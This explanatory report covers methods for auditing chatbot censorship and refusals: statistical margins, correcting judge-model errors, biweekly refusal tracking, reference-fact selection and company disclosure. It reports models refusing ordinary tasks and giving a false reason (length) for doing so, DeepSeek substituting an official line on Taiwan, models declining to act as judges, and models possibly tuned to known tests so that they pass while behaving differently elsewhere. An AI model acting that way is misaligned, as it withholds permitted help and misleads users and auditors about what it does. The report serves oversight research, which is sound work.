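Here p is the rate, written as a fraction, and n is the number of prompts. For a rate of 25% and 32 prompts, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 32), or about 15 percentage points. If many auditors each tested the model with their own random set of 32 prompts, about 95% of them would get a result within 15 points of the true rate. The table gives the margin for a single rate of 25% and for the difference between two such rates, such as those for China and another country.

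| Prompts per group | Effect of one changed answer | Margin for one rate | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 points | 30 points | 42 points |
| 32 | 3.1 points | 15 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 8 points | 12 points |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 4 points | 6 points |

The formula is only a rough guide for eight prompts. Matched prompts can somewhat narrow the margin of error for a difference, because the two versions share a subject and wording. Even so, with 32 prompts per country, a gap of 10 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

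Adding more prompts does not correct a biased selection. Frank attributes the changes between the two screens to the small number of prompts, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the result for Kimi K2. If a model restricts one sensitive question in ten, a random set of eight would include seven or more restricted questions less than once in a million tries. The first eight questions may have been unusually provocative, or the service may have behaved differently between the screens.

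Repeating prompts is also no substitute for writing more of them, because the margin of error depends mostly on the number of different prompts. Suppose an auditor sends 40 prompts ten times each. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the 400 responses are no more informative than 40, and the margin is about 13 points, not the 4 points that 400 independent responses would give. If the answers to each prompt are moderately alike, with a correlation of 0.5, the 400 responses are equivalent to about 73 independent ones, and the margin is 10 points. Repeats are still useful for showing whether a refusal is consistent.

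### Checking a judge model against people

An audit with thousands of responses needs a judge model, but judge models make systematic errors. Frank had a person and several models classify the same 96 answers. The person labelled 15 of them evasive. One judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 43 evasive, and the person agreed on only 14 of those. The following table reconstructs the counts.

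| | Person: evasive | Person: not evasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: evasive | 14 | 29 | 43 |
| Judge: not evasive | 1 | 52 | 53 |
| Total | 15 | 81 | 96 |

An auditor who relied on Gemini alone would therefore have reported an evasion rate of 45%, almost three times the person's 16%. With another judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 32%.

Gemini mostly went wrong on incomplete answers. The person classified about half of the 29 disputed answers as partly factual, about a quarter as generic filler and about a fifth as accurate. The judges mostly agreed on answers about Tiananmen but often disagreed on those about Uyghurs, so an audit could report a difference between topics that comes partly from the judge.

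Some models refuse to act as judges. Frank asked 20 models to classify answers about sensitive Chinese subjects, and several refused. Refusal sometimes varied between generations of one company's models, so an auditor who upgrades the judge halfway through a study may find that the new version refuses the task.

People also disagree with one another. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

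kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders each label 30 of 100 answers evasive. If they assigned those labels at random, they would both choose "evasive" for about 9 answers and "not evasive" for about 49, so they would agree on about 58%. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40. Kappa is well below 0.75 because chance could account for most of the agreement.

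Frank's coders reached a kappa of 1.0 for refusal but only 0.40 for evasion on 128 Chinese-language answers, which are separate from the 96 in the table. On those 96, two coders reached a kappa of 0.93 for evasion. They gave each answer one label from a list of eight, whereas each of the 128 could receive several labels, which may explain part of the difference. An auditor should therefore measure agreement again for each new set of answers and labels.

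Judges are much more reliable on refusals. The Oversight Board had reviewers label 390 responses without seeing the automatic labels. Its classifiers caught 201 of the 206 refusals and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 184. The Board had written separate criteria for each kind of request.

### Correcting a judge's count

If an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, a formula can correct the rate it reports:

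true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of evasive answers that the judge labels evasive. Specificity is the share of other answers that it does not label evasive. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

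In Frank's data, sensitivity is 14 ÷ 15, or about 0.93, and specificity is 52 ÷ 81, or about 0.64. The judge's observed rate was 45%, so the corrected rate is (0.45 + 0.64 − 1) ÷ (0.93 + 0.64 − 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.57, or about 16%. This has to match the person's count because sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same 96 answers. The formula is useful when the judge labels new answers that nobody has read. If the judge called 60% of 1,000 new answers evasive, the corrected rate would be about 42%.

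With these error rates, the judge overestimates evasion when the true rate is below about 84% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. It would label 36% of answers evasive even if none were. If it labels fewer than 36% evasive, the formula gives a negative rate, which suggests that the judge's error rates are different on the new answers.

A corrected rate can still be very uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a method for calculating a range that accounts for errors in both the human-labelled sample and the new one. For the 42% in the example, the 95% range is about 29% to 65%. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 96 human-labelled answers, only 15 of them evasive. Having the judge label another 10,000 answers would barely narrow the range, but ten times as many human labels would narrow it to about 35% to 49%.

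The correction makes little difference for a good refusal classifier. With the Oversight Board's error rates, its refusal rates of 34% and 14% would become about 33% and 12%.

An auditor should not assume that a judge's error rates on one model's answers apply to another's. Suppose two models each give evasive answers 16% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.64 for the first and 0.90 for the second because the second writes more clearly. The judge would label 45% of the first model's answers evasive, but only 23% of the second's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to justify any correction they share between models, and to state the size of the human-labelled sample. Two thirds of Frank's 96 answers came from models whose internal workings Frank had altered for an experiment, so error rates measured on this sample may not apply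 to ordinary models.

### Tracking refusals over time

Most audits describe a model at one moment. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* presents AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. The test covers 421 topics, with 401 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and fixed the version of each so that later edits could not affect the results. The system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of each page, and searches the replies for refusal phrases such as "I can't repeat".

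Overall refusal rates were between 1.2% and 3.9%, but DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics. AI Watchman also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication around then, but there is no evidence that it caused these increases.

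The rise for GPT-5 came from only two pages, so the researchers checked GPT-4.1's similar rise by sending several prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused the page on the history of abortion every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It openly refused the main abortion page 88 times. The other 12 times, its failure to repeat the page was less obvious. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular test, which suggests that a single run can miss a page the model usually refuses. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion probably had increased.

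A search for refusal phrases works only if the list matches the model's wording. The researchers needed an almost entirely new list when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, so a company can make refusals seem to fall by changing how its model words them. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the text's length as the reason, though the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. The search also misses responses that neither repeat the text nor openly refuse. One was a substitution, in which DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China".

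The task also limits what AI Watchman can show. Someone who asks a model to repeat a page already has it, so a refusal withholds nothing. The test is good at detecting changes in a company's restrictions, but an auditor would have to ask ordinary questions to find out what users can learn.

Running the test every week for a year would cost roughly $11,000 to $14,000 in API fees. The researchers estimate that repeating every prompt enough to measure random variation could multiply that cost by 100. It would be cheaper to send each prompt once, then repeat only the prompts whose results change and a random sample of the rest, to catch refusals the single run missed.

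### Who writes the reference facts

Casademunt and colleagues generated their reference facts by asking GPT-4.1-mini each of 90 questions 20 times and keeping each fact that appeared in at least three answers. Gemini 3 Flash, another American model, checked the facts. This produced more than 1,500 facts, which would have taken people a long time to write.

This method uses what an American model usually writes as the standard for a complete answer, so the lists will lack any fact that GPT-4.1-mini rarely mentions. The lists also have about 17 facts per question, more than a good three-sentence answer could mention, so longer answers tend to score higher. An auditor could use a model to suggest facts but have people choose the four or five that matter most.

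The people who choose which facts an answer should include should not all share one political outlook or come from one country. Two could draft lists separately, with a source for every fact, and a third could compare them. Some disputes will remain. For example, they might all accept that the police fired on a crowd but disagree about whether an answer must mention that protesters had thrown stones. The auditor could score the responses on the facts everyone agrees to include, then score them again with the disputed facts added. If that changes which model looks more complete, the auditor should report that the result depends on the choice of facts. The list should be final before anyone reads the responses, so that no one is tempted to add a fact because a particular model left it out.

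### Tuning a model to a known test

Companies have reason to train their models for the tests they expect the models to face. China's national standard already requires providers to test their models on banks of questions that the models must either refuse or answer. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes Chinese tests of general ability that include questions on the Party's political theory. One of them, C-Eval, has a section based on a compulsory university course in ideology and morals. A model could learn to give official answers on these tests and factual answers on an auditor's test, and so pass both.

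Tests of ability offer a possible example. According to one published claim, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed at about the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But when CAISI tested it on software problems that CAISI had written, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. This doesn't prove that anyone trained the model on the public tests, since the new problems may have required different skills.

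An auditor can check for tuning by publishing half of the questions and keeping the other half private. Suppose a model's answers contain 85% of the reference facts for the public questions and 55% for equally difficult private ones. If earlier versions of the model scored the same on both halves, tuning is a likely explanation. A company can read whatever auditors send to its service, so the auditor would need to write new private questions for each round and could publish the old ones afterwards so that others can check the work. With open-weight models, the auditor can avoid this problem by running them on a separate computer.

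### What companies would have to disclose

Even a careful audit can show only what a model does, not whether a government asked for it. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish their policy on government demands that conflict with human rights law, and to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers at any stage from training to release. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country and the restriction.

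Google, Meta and X already publish figures on government requests to remove content. In 2024 Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. A chatbot could give a similar notice when it refuses a request. Notices would be harder to provide for omissions and substitutions, because the company may not know which answers its training has changed.

Companies that build products on other companies' models would also have to name those models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that people in the European Union could encounter Chinese government narratives through a chatbot without knowing it runs on a Chinese model. In the agency's tests, developers who built on such models struggled to remove the official guidance. If auditors knew the underlying model, they could at least identify which existing results might apply.

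Auditors would also benefit from more technical information:

- the dates of all updates, including small ones, and access to older versions for comparison
- the political subjects that filters block, and how often they block them in each country and language
- the hidden instructions that the app adds to conversations
- the share of training text that comes from state media, including copies on other sites

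Companies can reasonably keep some details of their filters secret, for example to stop people from getting around a rule on weapons. They have much less reason to hide that a chatbot won't discuss a protest. But the companies under the most government pressure may be the least free to disclose such refusals. Under delegated enforcement, a company may also restrict its model before anyone asks, and could then truthfully report that it had received no government requests.
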